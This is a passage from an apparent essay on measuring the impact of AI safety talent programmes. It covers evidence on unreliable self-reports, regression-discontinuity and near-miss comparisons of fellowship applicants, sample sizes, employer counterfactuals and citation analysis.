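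When the experimenters asked students directly whether the word pairs had affected them, about a third said they probably had. But the number who reported an influence was often wrong. The experimenters estimated the true number for each pair by comparing students who had learned it with students who hadn't. The reported number ranged from 0% to 244% of that estimate, depending on the word. For some words nobody noticed a real effect, and for others more than twice as many people reported an effect as had experienced one. If alumni are similar, asking "did this programme influence you?" could produce too many yeses for one programme and too few for another, which would make any ranking of the two unreliable.

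People also credit things that made no difference. In another experiment, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Cutting a description of the baby's messy crib had no detectable effect on how moving readers found the scene. Yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the scene's impact.

In an older study, from 1931, Norman Maier found that people can credit one influence with the effect of another. They had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at the same time. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and most soon thought of making a pendulum. Fewer than a third said the swinging cord had helped, even after persistent questioning. Maier had first shown some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord. All of them said this hint had helped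 and the swinging cord hadn't.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a decision by asking themselves what would plausibly lead to it, rather than by looking back at how they reached it. Nisbett and a colleague tested this by giving women a long file about a job applicant and varying five details, such as whether the applicant had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant and said how each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect someone.

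| Quality rated | Correlation between readers' explanations and the real effects | Correlation between readers' explanations and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers explained their ratings of intelligence very well, but outsiders did just as well, because it is common knowledge that good grades make a person seem clever. For the other three qualities, the readers' explanations were nearly useless and closely resembled the outsiders' guesses.

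This mainly affects answers to open questions about what mattered most in a career. People in AI safety know the usual story, in which someone reads a famous book, joins a student group and then does a fellowship, and they may give those answers partly because they fit the story. The error would then favour well-known influences over obscure ones. It would also favour big influences over small ones, if people look for causes as large as their effects, as Nisbett and Wilson expected. They also expected people to overlook things that didn't happen, such as a job offer that never came. An evaluator could check for reliance on the shared story by asking people outside a programme to guess what its alumni will say. If the guesses match the alumni's answers, those answers could have come from the story, though they may still be right.

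### Defending a choice they didn't make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested people's explanations of their choices by sometimes asking them to explain a choice they hadn't made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed the person the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Three times per person, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

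People noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Counting those who said afterwards that they had noticed something raises the figure to at most 26%. Most people explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected, sometimes praising a feature that only the rejected face had. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations just as detailed, emotional and confident as the others.

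Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that later interviews had ruled out the possibility that people noticed the switch but were too polite to mention it. The effect extends beyond faces. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, secretly swapped jams and teas that people had just chosen, and people detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the choice was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, they missed at least half.

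For careers, these results mostly weaken the evidence from interviews. An alumna's confidence and detail don't show that she is right about how a mentor changed her plans, since the participants who defended the wrong face were also confident and detailed. The experiments show that people can invent reasons, but not which programmes or books would get undue credit when they do, so the direction of the error is unknown.

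### What the critics dispute

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong. In *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), Adair and Spinner argued that Nisbett and Wilson's review was selective and that participants may have been responding to what the experimenters seemed to want. Two other replies are more useful here because they help separate good questions about careers from bad ones.

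Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people can accurately report what they were paying attention to if someone asks them soon enough about a specific occasion. In one card-sorting study they cite, people's stated reasons were consistent with where they had put the card on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. Ericsson and Simon thought Nisbett and Wilson's participants had failed because many of the questions came too late or let people answer without consulting their memories.

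Their argument casts doubt on answers to counterfactual questions. Asking people how they would have reacted under different conditions, they wrote, "can never tap subjects' memories", because the answer was never in memory. "Would you be working in AI safety without MATS?" is such a question, and an alumna can only estimate what would have happened. She may still estimate it better than a stranger, because she knows about the job offer she turned down and the master's degree she was considering.

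The other reply, Newell and Shanks's *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), challenges Nisbett and Wilson's best-known experiment. In that experiment, 52 passers-by examined four identical pairs of stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

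Newell and Shanks think the passers-by may have been right that they chose by quality. People tend to look from left to right. If they compare each pair with the one before, and prefer the newer pair when it seems no worse, they end up with the last one. Position then affects only the order in which they judge the pairs. Newell and Shanks point out that someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes Thursday's has not been unconsciously influenced by the day of the week.

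They make a similar distinction between near and distant causes. Suppose a diner orders spinach because she believes it is healthy, and she believes this because her mother told her years ago that it was full of iron. She can explain her order correctly even if she has forgotten what her mother said.

This is a good defence of people's self-knowledge, but it doesn't help field-builders much. A researcher may know that she took a job in AI safety because she thinks the risk is serious and the work suits her. Her funder wants to know who persuaded her that the risk was serious, and that person is the equivalent of the diner's mother. Questions about influences therefore tend to undercount early and distant ones, such as a remark at a student group, and favour recent ones, such as the fellowship just before the job. A memorable book could be an exception.

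Newell and Shanks also describe a more encouraging study, in which doctors decided whether to prescribe drugs for 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, each doctor looked at 12 bar charts showing how much weight different doctors had given to each symptom or test result, and picked the three most like their own approach. Their own chart was among the three 48% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. People may therefore be able to recognize influences that they can't put into words, which is a reason to show survey respondents a list. But the result may not apply to careers, because the doctors had made the same kind of decision 130 times and most people choose a career only a few times.

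### How much smaller the laboratory choices were

Choosing a career matters far more than choosing a detergent or a photograph of a face. Someone who leaves finance for AI safety has usually spent months thinking about it, discussing it with friends and filling in applications, and she would notice if she were given a different job from the one she chose. It would be a mistake to assume that people are wrong about their careers as often as they were about the photographs, and these experiments give an evaluator no basis for halving every self-reported effect.

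In other ways, careers are harder to explain. Participants in the experiments usually answered within minutes, while alumni have to look back over years and many more influences. People also can't check their explanations against what would have happened otherwise. The experiments show that sincere, fluent explanations can be mistaken, which is a reason to look for other evidence, but they don't show how large the mistakes are in surveys of AI safety researchers.

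### Remembering what happened years ago

Surveys also ask for facts about the past, which researchers can check against old records. *On the "Remembrance of Things Past"* (Henry, Moffitt and colleagues, 1994) studied a large group of 18-year-olds whom researchers had followed since birth. It compared their memories with the records in seven areas, including changes of address, injuries, reading ability and delinquency. Agreement was lowest for subjective matters, such as how they had felt and how their families had got on.

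Even where memories correlated with records, the two could still be far apart. If every alumnus remembered becoming interested in AI safety exactly a year later than they actually did, the correlation would be perfect and every date would be wrong. The study suggests that answers to "when did you start this job?" are more trustworthy than answers to "how committed were you before the course?", but it doesn't show in which direction people would misremember their commitment.

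In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell got students to change their opinions by having them write essays against their own views, then asked what they had thought a week earlier. The students gave their new opinions as their old ones, although a comparison group remembered their earlier opinions accurately. Someone whom a course had persuaded that AI is dangerous might similarly believe that she had always thought so. Asking people whether the course changed their minds would then understate its effect.

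Errors in dates can give a programme too much credit. People often remember events as more recent than they were, which survey researchers call forward telescoping. In the 1960s, the US Census Bureau found that people asked about recent home repairs included work from before the period in question. Suppose a student becomes interested in AI safety in March and starts a course in June, but two years later dates her interest to August. The course then seems to have caused an interest she already had. But she may also misdate the course, so we can't assume that questions about acceleration always give programmes too much credit.

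How people feel about their lives now can also affect what they remember. Reuben, Moffitt and Caspi studied recollections of childhood adversity and concluded that relying on them overestimates the effect of adversity on self-reported outcomes. Similarly, alumni who are happy with their careers might speak well of both their fellowship and their success, which would make the two look more closely connected than they are. Reuben and his colleagues recommend objective measures of outcomes. For a fellowship, that could mean checking alumni's jobs and publications instead of asking them how well they are doing.

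### Claiming too large a share

When two people do something together, each tends to claim more than half of it. Ross and Sicoly (1979), in *Egocentric biases in availability and attribution*, ran five experiments on this, with participants including 37 married couples and 158 college basketball players. The husbands and wives separately marked a point on a line from "primarily wife" to "primarily husband" to show who was responsible for various activities. If a wife claims 60% of the cooking and her husband claims 55%, their claims add up to 115%. Across the experiments, people remembered their own contributions more easily than other people's.

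When people's claimed shares of the cooking total more than 100%, at least one person must be wrong, but the total doesn't show who. Claims under the but-for test can all be true even when they total more than 100%.

The bias mainly affects questions that ask people to divide up credit, and its direction depends on who answers. Alumni will probably give too much credit to their own reading and persistence and too little to a programme, while staff will remember all the help they gave. Ross and Sicoly open with the example of two researchers deciding who should be first author, and a mentor and a fellow could easily disagree in the same way about a joint paper. Some respondents to the 2020 survey had run the student group they credited, and they may have overrated it because they remembered all the work they put into it.

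### Judging one's own progress

Many courses ask participants to rate their own skills before and after. The psychologist George Howard showed in the late 1970s that training can change what people mean by their ratings, a problem known as response shift. For example, a civil servant might rate her understanding of AI policy at 6 out of 10 before a course, then discover during it how much she didn't know. Afterwards she rates herself at 6 again, though she now thinks she started at 3. This kind of response shift makes before-and-after ratings understate what people learned.

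Howard's solution was to ask people at the end both how good they were now and how good they had been before. The civil servant's ratings would then show a gain of 3 points. In his studies, these gains tended to agree better with outside measures of improvement than gains from ordinary before-and-after ratings did.

However, people asked to rate their past selves may remember themselves as worse than they were. In 1984, Michael Conway and Michael Ross reported an experiment with a study-skills course that didn't improve students' grades. Students who had taken it remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, while students on the waiting list showed no such bias. People who have given up weeks for a course may want to believe that it worked. So comparing ratings made before and after a course can miss real learning, while relying only on ratings made at the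 end can suggest learning that didn't happen. When the aim is to measure knowledge, testing people before and after the course would avoid both problems.

### Remedies for faulty memory

The simplest way to avoid forgetting is to ask people sooner. Newell and Shanks say that a fair test of self-knowledge must, among other things, be immediate. They cite experiments in which people who rated the importance of each clue after every decision knew quite well what they were relying on. A programme could send alumni a short form every few months, asking what they have read, whom they have met, what they have applied for and what they plan to do next.

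A form that people fill in every few months should ask about events and plans more than causes. Nisbett and Wilson's participants gave wrong explanations within seconds, so asking people soon doesn't ensure that their explanations are right. Nobody can know which of this month's conversations will matter in five years. Repeatedly asking people what is influencing their career could also make them think about it more than they otherwise would. But a note that someone applied to a fellowship two weeks after meeting a researcher would still be useful years later, when both might have forgotten the meeting.

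Interviewers can use an event-history calendar for events that nobody recorded. The interviewer and respondent fill in a timeline together, starting with things that are easy to date, such as degrees, jobs and house moves, and then placing other events around them. In a randomised comparison from 2001, Robert Belli and colleagues found that calendars produced more accurate reports of moves, income and unemployment than a standard list of questions. A calendar could help to show whether someone's interest in AI safety began before or after a course, and how long they took to find a job, but it can't show whether the course was the reason.

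A programme could measure errors in alumni's memories by asking what they had planned to do when they applied, then comparing their answers with their application forms. Suppose that 70 of 100 alumni working in AI safety had written that they planned such a career, but only 50 remember planning one. If the programme counted everyone without a plan as a recruit, it would count 50 recruits based on their memories and 30 based on the forms. Applicants may exaggerate their commitment, so it would be better to compare other facts, such as when they first heard of AI safety. BlueDot has the forms for its 2022 course, so it could ask those alumni now.

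People can remember events perfectly and still be wrong about what caused them. To test whether people are right about what influenced their careers, a programme would need to control the influence, as the psychologists did. Suppose an advice service has 1,000 suitable applicants and offers calls to 500 of them by lottery. Three years later, 60 of those 500 work in AI safety, compared with 45 of the other 500, so the calls added about 15 people. If 30 of the 60 say they wouldn't have entered the field without the call, their answers overstate its effect by a factor of two. The service could use that factor to roughly correct its surveys of people it advised in other years.

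## Comparing participants with similar people who did not take part

A fellowship can compare its fellows with the applicants it rejected, whose names, scores and contact details it already has. If applicants who narrowly missed a place enter AI safety almost as often as fellows do, the fellowship probably isn't the reason most fellows entered.

### What the 2026 audit found

Laura Thomas-Walters looked for comparisons like this in her 2026 audit of 17 AI safety talent programmes, including MATS, BlueDot Impact, AI Safety Camp and ERA. She used AI to search for published results, then checked every figure against the programme's own pages. None of the 17 had published outcomes for rejected applicants or for any other comparison group. Every programme that mentioned a counterfactual relied on asking participants. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results.

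Thomas-Walters estimates that at least $70 million has been spent on these programmes, and thinks the best-funded ones disclose the least. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only one to publish a full outside assessment. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the camp probably commissioned it because fundraising was going badly, and that better-funded programmes had less reason to do so. That may explain the pattern, but outsiders still have no more evidence about the well-funded programmes.

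For BlueDot, the audit cites only the claim that 25% of graduates find impactful roles, although BlueDot had also published a much more careful study of its 2022 course. That study had no comparison group, so the count of zero is still correct. However, the count covers only what programmes have published. According to Kidd, Coefficient Giving has carried out several detailed internal investigations of MATS's impact and never released them.

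Nobody appears to have published a randomised or near-miss study of AI safety outreach since the audit. A newer survey of MATS alumni, from 2025, had 123 respondents and no comparison group. An unsigned working analysis treats its results as an upper bound.

### How a cutoff creates a comparison

Comparing all fellows with all rejected applicants would overstate a fellowship's effect, because the fellowship chose the fellows for their promise. Thomas-Walters recommends regression discontinuity, which estimates a programme's effect by comparing applicants just above and just below the acceptance cutoff. If the cutoff is 70 out of 100, someone who scored 71 is probably much like someone who scored 69, but only the first gets an offer.

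For a fellowship with scored applications, the study would go like this:

1. Choose the outcome before looking at any results. Thomas-Walters proposes full-time AI safety work 18 months after the decision, with publications as a secondary outcome.
2. List the applicants by score and mark who received an offer.
3. Find out what each person was doing 18 months later, using the same method for everyone.
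4. Fit one line to the outcomes of people below the cutoff and another to the outcomes of people above it.
5. Measure the gap between the two lines at the cutoff.

In symbols, if *s* is the score, *c* the cutoff and *Y* the outcome (1 for someone working in AI safety, 0 for anyone else), the effect of an offer is

lim(*s*↓*c*) E[*Y* | *s*] − lim(*s*↑*c*) E[*Y* | *s*],

which is the expected outcome just above the cutoff minus the expected outcome just below it.

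Suppose 55% of applicants who scored between 70 and 80 are working in AI safety, compared with 25% of those who scored between 60 and 70. The raw gap is 30 percentage points. But the lines show that the share rises by one percentage point for each extra point of score, even among people who received the same decision. The average scores in the two groups are 75 and 65, so at a score of exactly 70, the upper line is at 50% and the lower line is at 30%. The offer accounts for 20 percentage points of the gap, and the other 10 come from the accepted applicants having been stronger to begin with.

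Some people decline their offers, and others get in from a waiting list. If 90% of people just above the cutoff take part and 10% of those just below do, being above the cutoff raises participation by 80 percentage points. Dividing a 20-point difference in outcomes between the two groups by 0.8 gives an effect of 25 points for people whose participation depended on which side of the cutoff they fell.

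This works only if nothing else changes abruptly at the cutoff. Staff who like a candidate with a score of 69 might find a reason to add a point, which would place their favourites just above the cutoff. An evaluator can look for unusually many scores of 70, and check whether people on either side of the cutoff had similar qualifications and AI safety experience when they applied.

Thomas-Walters argues that selection is so imprecise that applicants who narrowly missed out are probably about as good as those who narrowly got in. She cites a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers. The average rating hardly changed over time, but changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale, and one of the two strongest performers was initially rated below average. Such ratings can't reliably separate two applicants who are half a point apart.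 Regression discontinuity would still work if the scores were accurate, because its fitted lines account for better applicants tending to have better outcomes. Imprecision matters more for a simpler comparison of the two groups without fitted lines.

One reader of the audit, who had run hiring panels in industry, warned that panellists can mean different things by the same score. That would make scores a worse guide to talent, but it wouldn't bias the comparison as long as the programme used them to decide whom to admit. Another reader, who had worked with ML4Good, said cutoffs aren't always arbitrary, since some programmes admit everyone who meets a fixed standard. The comparison also works with a fixed standard, as long as staff don't move it to let in someone they like.

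### Finding the real cutoff at MATS

A programme can score every applicant and still have no usable cutoff in those scores. According to an unsigned working analysis of applications to MATS (2026), about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort. A language model graded their materials, and the mentors' research streams then ranked roughly the top 600. MATS made about 120 offers and put 63 more people on a waiting list.

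Looking for a discontinuity between the 600th and 601st applicants would reveal nothing about the fellowship, because applicants just above and just below that line had almost no chance of a place. The streams almost never ranked anyone from the bottom tenth of the 600, so the 590th applicant had nearly the same chance as the 610th.

Cutoffs on the mentors' own ranked lists determined who got in. Each list is very short, with about 120 fellows spread over about 100 mentors, so an evaluator would have to combine them, perhaps by comparing the last person each stream accepted with the first it put on the waiting list. This would be weaker than a comparison at a mechanical cutoff, because the mentors may have had good reasons for their order, but still much better than no comparison.

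In the same analysis, information from the application explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows in three earlier cohorts, although the summary gives the figure as "at most ~25%". A coding test helped to predict who was admitted, but not how mentors later rated them. Only admitted applicants have ratings, and a test can look useless among people who all did well on it. These figures therefore don't show that MATS could have picked 120 of the 2,200 applicants at random and done as well.

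### Three earlier studies

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied a competition much like a selective fellowship, in which recent PhDs applied for grants from a €2 billion Dutch research programme. Over the next eight years, applicants whose review scores were just above the funding threshold accumulated more than twice as much research funding as those just below it, a difference of €180,000.

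The researchers found no evidence that the winners did better later because of what the first grant let them achieve. Winning the grant seems to have been an advantage in itself. Part of the gap also arose because people who narrowly lost applied for further grants less often.

A near-miss comparison of fellowship applicants measures the difference between being accepted and being rejected, and rejection can itself do harm. Suppose that 40% of a group would enter AI safety if the fellowship had never existed, that acceptance raises this to 50%, and that the disappointment of rejection lowers it to 30%. The study would find an effect of 20 percentage points, although acceptance adds only 10. The other 10 come from rejection discouraging some applicants from entering the field.

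*Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* reports that, after two years, the organisers of a student effective altruism fellowship at Yale had found no evidence that their interview rankings predicted how engaged fellows became. They decided against measuring engagement among rejected applicants, because the fellowship itself makes people more engaged and rejection might put people off. That was sensible for testing the rankings, but estimating the fellowship's effect would have required data on those applicants. In a later round, the organisers admitted everyone they interviewed, which gave them a better test of the rankings but left no rejected interviewees to compare with the fellows.

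The second study shows that a cutoff can help separate the effects of a programme's parts. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee (2018) examined Start-Up Chile, an accelerator that gave new companies $40,000 and office space without taking a share of them. A second competition gave some of those companies training and mentoring as well. Using the cutoffs in both competitions, they found no evidence that money and office space alone improved a company's performance, but companies that also got training and mentoring did significantly better. AI safety fellowships bundle money, office space and mentoring in much the same way. A fellowship that picks some of its fellows for an extension or a better-known mentor could make a similar comparison.

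Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024) came closer to AI safety field-building by surveying people who did and didn't attend EAGx, a series of effective altruism conferences. They used a difference-in-differences design, which removes fixed differences between the groups by comparing how much each one changed. For example, if attenders went from volunteering five hours a week to eight while non-attenders went from two to four, the estimated effect is (8 − 5) − (4 − 2), or one hour a week.

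That estimate is right only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the conference. People often sign up for a conference when their interest is already growing, which would make the conference look more effective than it was. As Thomas-Walters points out, EAGx had an admissions process, so the study could have compared attendees with applicants who were narrowly rejected, but it didn't.

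### How many people a study needs

The biggest practical obstacle is the size of the cohorts. Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a real effect of a given size. Researchers commonly aim for 80%, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no effect. For two equal groups in which shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ enter the field, the number of people needed in each group is about

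7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Telling 60% from 40% takes 7.85 × 0.48 / 0.04, or about 94 people per group. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

| Shares to tell apart | Per group, if a lottery decides who gets in | Per group, with regression discontinuity |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 94 | About 380 |
| 55% and 45% | 390 | About 1,560 |

The last column assumes that scores are spread evenly and that a straight line fits the data on each side of the cutoff. Under these assumptions, the study needs four times as many people because it has to estimate the value at the end of each line, which is much less certain than the value in the middle. Including applicants further from the cutoff increases the sample size, but those people are less alike and a straight line may no longer fit.

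LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people at a time and ARENA about 30, too few for a useful study of a single cohort. MATS has about 120 fellows in a cohort, not 60 as the audit suggests. Even so, comparing the 63 people on its 2026 waiting list with the 63 most similar accepted fellows would reliably detect only a difference of about 24 percentage points or more, such as 62% against 38%. Combining five cohorts of that size would lower this to about 11 points.

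Thomas-Walters therefore wants programmes to pool their data. They would have to record how far each applicant scored above or below the cutoff that applied to them, since a 70 at one fellowship may be equivalent to a 50 at another. The result would be an average across all the programmes, which could hide the fact that one is excellent and another useless, but it would still be useful to a funder that supports most of them.

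A reader who works at the Centre for Effective Altruism worried that a small study would find no effect and people would conclude that the programmes don't work. Another reader replied that failing to detect an effect isn't evidence that there is none. An evaluator can make this mistake less likely by reporting a confidence interval. If 39 of 63 fellows and 32 of 63 near-miss applicants entered the field, the difference is 11 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to +28. A funder could then ask whether the programme would be worth its cost if the true effect were 5 points, or only if it were 20.

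### Whether the people near the cutoff are the ones who matter

The reader who had worked with ML4Good raised a more basic objection. They thought that in a typical cohort of 15, the best three often achieve more than the other 12 put together, and that the programme is mostly run for those three. Regression discontinuity compares the 15th applicant with the 16th, so it would never compare one of the top three with someone just as good who missed out.

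The reader from the Centre for Effective Altruism had raised a similar worry, and Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. If the fellowship adds little to their success, its effect could be largest for applicants near the cutoff.

Either could be right, depending on how much the fellowship speeds up the best people. If a year of a typical fellow's work is one unit, an offer that raises a marginal applicant's chance of a ten-year career by 20 percentage points adds 2 units on average. For a star who does ten times as much useful work each year and would have entered the field anyway, starting six months sooner adds 5 units, but starting one month sooner adds less than 1. A near-miss study would not measure the star's gain in either case.

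The study can show whether the fellowship should admit a few more or a few fewer people, because it compares applicants near the cutoff. A funder deciding whether to close the fellowship also needs to know how it affects the strongest applicants, and will have to rely on weaker evidence for that, such as interviews and records of the offers those applicants turned down.

Some rejected applicants also apply again. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, from the same unsigned analysis, reports that 569 of the 2,200 applicants in 2026 had applied before. Others join different programmes. Suppose any fellowship raises a person's chance of entering the field from 30% to 60%, and 40% of near-miss applicants find a place on another one. Then 42% of near-miss applicants will enter the field, and the measured effect will be 18 percentage points instead of 30.

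The estimate of 18 is about right if the funder wants to know the effect of closing one fellowship while the others have spare places, because its applicants could have gone to those instead. It would badly understate the effect of closing every fellowship. If the other fellowships were full, each near-miss applicant who got into one would have taken someone else's place.

### Ryan Kidd's case for MATS

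Kidd first argues that the audit tests MATS against the wrong aim, since MATS mainly tries to help people progress faster. He adds that MATS deliberately picks the strongest applicants, who would presumably go elsewhere if they had a better option, such as a full-time job at a respected AI safety organisation. That is good evidence that most fellows had no better offer when they accepted, but they might have had one six months later. His examples include Jesse Hoogland, who thinks MATS probably brought forward the research agenda at his organisation, Timaeus, by more than a year.

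Thomas-Walters thinks a cutoff study is easier when a programme aims to speed up people's entry into the field, because start dates are usually public. An evaluator could record the month in which each fellow and near-miss applicant began full-time AI safety work. If the fellows began eight months earlier on average, but equal numbers from both groups had entered by the end of the study, the programme would have sped up entry without adding entrants. A single check at 18 months can't distinguish faster entry from additional entrants.

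Kidd's stronger arguments are against randomisation. A reader who works in global health had suggested that MATS choose one cohort by lottery from its best applicants. Kidd objected that transformative AI may be only a few years away, so every cohort matters. Mentors are unpaid volunteers who choose their own fellows, and the best mentors want to work only with the best people. He also thought the results would arrive late, since the most important outcomes, such as new organisations, typically take 6 to 18 months to appear. The first reader conceded that a lottery would be a bit unfair to the best applicants. Another reader thought it could be fair if the ranking is mostly noise and applicants know the rules in advance.

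A lottery needn't override the mentors. Forty mentors could each name two people they would be equally happy to take as their last fellow, and a coin toss could decide between them. But with 40 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 30 points or more. Detecting a difference of about 14 points would take five such rounds. Kidd therefore has good reason to doubt that one randomised round would be worth the trouble, even if the delay and the mentors' objections could be overcome.

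His arguments are much weaker against a study of past applicants. As Thomas-Walters pointed out, such a study wouldn't change who gets in, take up mentors' time or make any cohort worse. No one would have to wait either, because people who applied in 2023 and 2024 passed the 18-month mark long ago.

The global health reader pointed out that a programme could analyse its past data privately and publish the results only if they were good. To prevent this, Thomas-Walters recommends publishing the outcome definitions and method of analysis, with a public timestamp, before anyone looks at the data. She would also keep the people who judge the outcomes from knowing who was accepted. Many fellows list MATS on LinkedIn, so someone would have to remove that line from each profile before the judges saw it.

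Applicants gave their details for an admissions decision, so a programme can't simply reuse those details to study careers. Thomas-Walters says the programme needs either fresh consent or a documented legitimate-interests assessment, which is a written justification for using the data without asking again. She would also replace names with codes and publish nothing about individuals. Asking for fresh consent would bring back the problem of people not replying, and rejected applicants may be the least inclined to help. For future cohorts, a consent checkbox on the application form would avoid this if most people tick it.

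Kidd also questioned whether an independent evaluator would do better than Coefficient Giving, whose staff know the research and include many of the best-qualified people. Some readers replied that choosing between grants is different from measuring what a programme caused. Kidd agreed that a capable independent team would be preferable, and said he would fund one himself if not for the conflict of interest. One reader suggested that Coefficient Giving could publish its own analyses of the largest grants in the meantime.

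### Asking employers who else they would have hired

Even a perfect near-miss study can show a large effect when the field has gained nobody. Suppose 200 equally good applicants are competing for 100 jobs, and half of them narrowly miss out on a fellowship that the other half receive. If employers ignored the fellowship, they would hire 50 people from each group. If they favoured fellows, they might hire 70 fellows and 30 near-miss applicants. The study would then show an effect of 40 percentage points, although 100 people would have jobs either way. The same could happen if a lottery decided who got the fellowship. The Dutch grants may have worked partly like this, since winning one grant was an advantage in getting the next.

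Alumni can't detect this because they rarely know who came second, but employers do know. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they hire an alumnus, who the other finalists were and what they would have done if this person hadn't applied. If the manager would have hired someone just as good, the programme changed who got the job. If the post would have stayed empty for six months, hiring the alumnus added at least six months of work.

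A manager who has worked with someone for two years will find it hard to imagine having hired someone else, and has reasons to believe the choice was a good one. Many employers score their finalists, so a record made before the decision could show how close the second candidate was. The evaluator should also find out whether that candidate took another AI safety job, because the field may still have gained someone if they did.

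The closest thing to this kind of evidence that Thomas-Walters found came from 80,000 Hours, which said that in 15 of its headhunting placements, the employer hadn't otherwise been considering the person it hired. This supports the claim that 80,000 Hours made the introduction, but it doesn't show how much worse the employer's own candidates were.

General accounts of the job market differ. Julian Hazell of Open Philanthropy wrote in *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives* (2025) that important institutions compete fiercely for a small pool of qualified people, and that he is regularly asked to suggest candidates. His employer funds talent programmes but also hears from many of the organisations that are hiring. A 2026 review of the field that Thomas-Walters cites found shortages of senior mentors, experienced operations staff and grantmakers, and estimated that research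 programmes would produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows that year. If both are right, a programme that supplies an experienced manager probably adds more than one that supplies another junior researcher, even if their placement rates are the same.

Employers could settle some of this with records they already keep. Thomas-Walters lists four such records: how long posts stay open, how often employers readvertise them, how many people apply for each and why searches fail. MATS could also ask the hiring managers it interviewed in late 2025 how often they had a good second choice for their last five hires.

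A programme may also benefit employers even if it adds nobody to the field. A fellowship that has tested 100 people for three months saves employers some of the work of screening candidates. Thomas-Walters accepted this when a reader raised it, and suggested asking managers what it would have cost them to find the same person. The question about runners-up doesn't work for alumni who start organisations, such as Apollo Research, because founders don't compete with other applicants for the role. For them, an evaluator would have to ask funders and other researchers whether anyone else was about to do similar work.

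## Tracing influence on ideas

Near-miss studies follow people who applied to a programme, but field-building also affects people who never apply to one. It can change which problems researchers study, which terms they use and which risks they take seriously.

Evaluators can look for changes like this in citations, the wording of papers, dated documents and opinion surveys. These sources are fairly good evidence that an idea spread, but much weaker evidence of who spread it.

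### Counting citations

A citation count is the number of later works that cite a given work. It includes citations from people field-builders have never heard of, such as a robotics researcher who cites a safety paper. A citation network links each paper to the papers it cites. Analysts follow these links back from recent work to find the early papers that most routes pass through. The network can also show whether mainstream machine learning papers cite safety research or whether safety researchers mostly cite one another.

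Citations are least reliable for the most successful ideas. Once everyone in a field knows an idea, authors stop citing its source, which the sociologist Robert Merton called "obliteration by incorporation". Suppose 100 papers a year use an idea and 80 of them cite the original. Ten years later, 2,000 papers a year use it, but only 60 cite the original. Citations have fallen by a quarter, while use has grown twentyfold. An evaluator could correct for this by reading a random sample of papers that use the idea and checking how many cite its source.

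Authors also cite papers they disagree with or haven't read. Much of the early thinking about AI safety appeared in blog posts and forum comments, which academics could read and use without citing. Even an accurate count can't show whether someone else would have published the same idea a year later.

### Searching papers for terms

Searching for phrases associated with an idea finds papers that use the idea without citing anyone, but the results depend heavily on which phrases are chosen. In 2026, one researcher published a genealogy of AI safety that included searches for 23 research directions. For each direction, the researcher counted papers on arXiv, a site where AI researchers post their work, whose title or abstract contained any of several related phrases.

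Some searches were too broad. Searching for "interpretability" alone found research into what happens inside an AI system, but also a lot of general machine learning work. Narrower phrases cut the count severalfold. A search for work on truthfulness mostly found ordinary research on factual errors in language models, so the compiler left its results out of the field's total.

The search for "agent foundations", the mathematical study of idealised agents, returned hardly anything from before 2024. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, had turned to this work in 2013. The research is older than the term, so dating the idea by searching for the term would put it about ten years too late.

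These are some of the results after the compiler's corrections:

| Year | Papers on training AI with human feedback | Papers on interpretability | All AI safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 25 | 69 | 351 |
| 2022 | 43 | 81 | 427 |
| 2023 | 275 | 125 | 890 |
| 2024 | 1,010 | 257 | 2,191 |
| 2025 | 1,777 | 657 | 3,813 |

The last column comes from a separate search that used phrases specific to safety and counted each paper once, so the other columns are not subsets of it. The number of papers in that column grew elevenfold in four years, but field-building doesn't account for all of that growth. Most of it followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and AI research of every kind was expanding. The share of all AI papers that deal with safety would be a better measure. If the total number of AI papers doubled over the same period, for example, the share grew about fivefold.

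### A history built from dated events

The genealogy also contains 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, involving 129 people and organisations and 18 research directions. For each event, the compiler recorded the year, actor, direction, type (such as a founding, publication or grant), any sum of money, a link to a primary source and a confidence rating. The compiler then grouped the directions into broader families.

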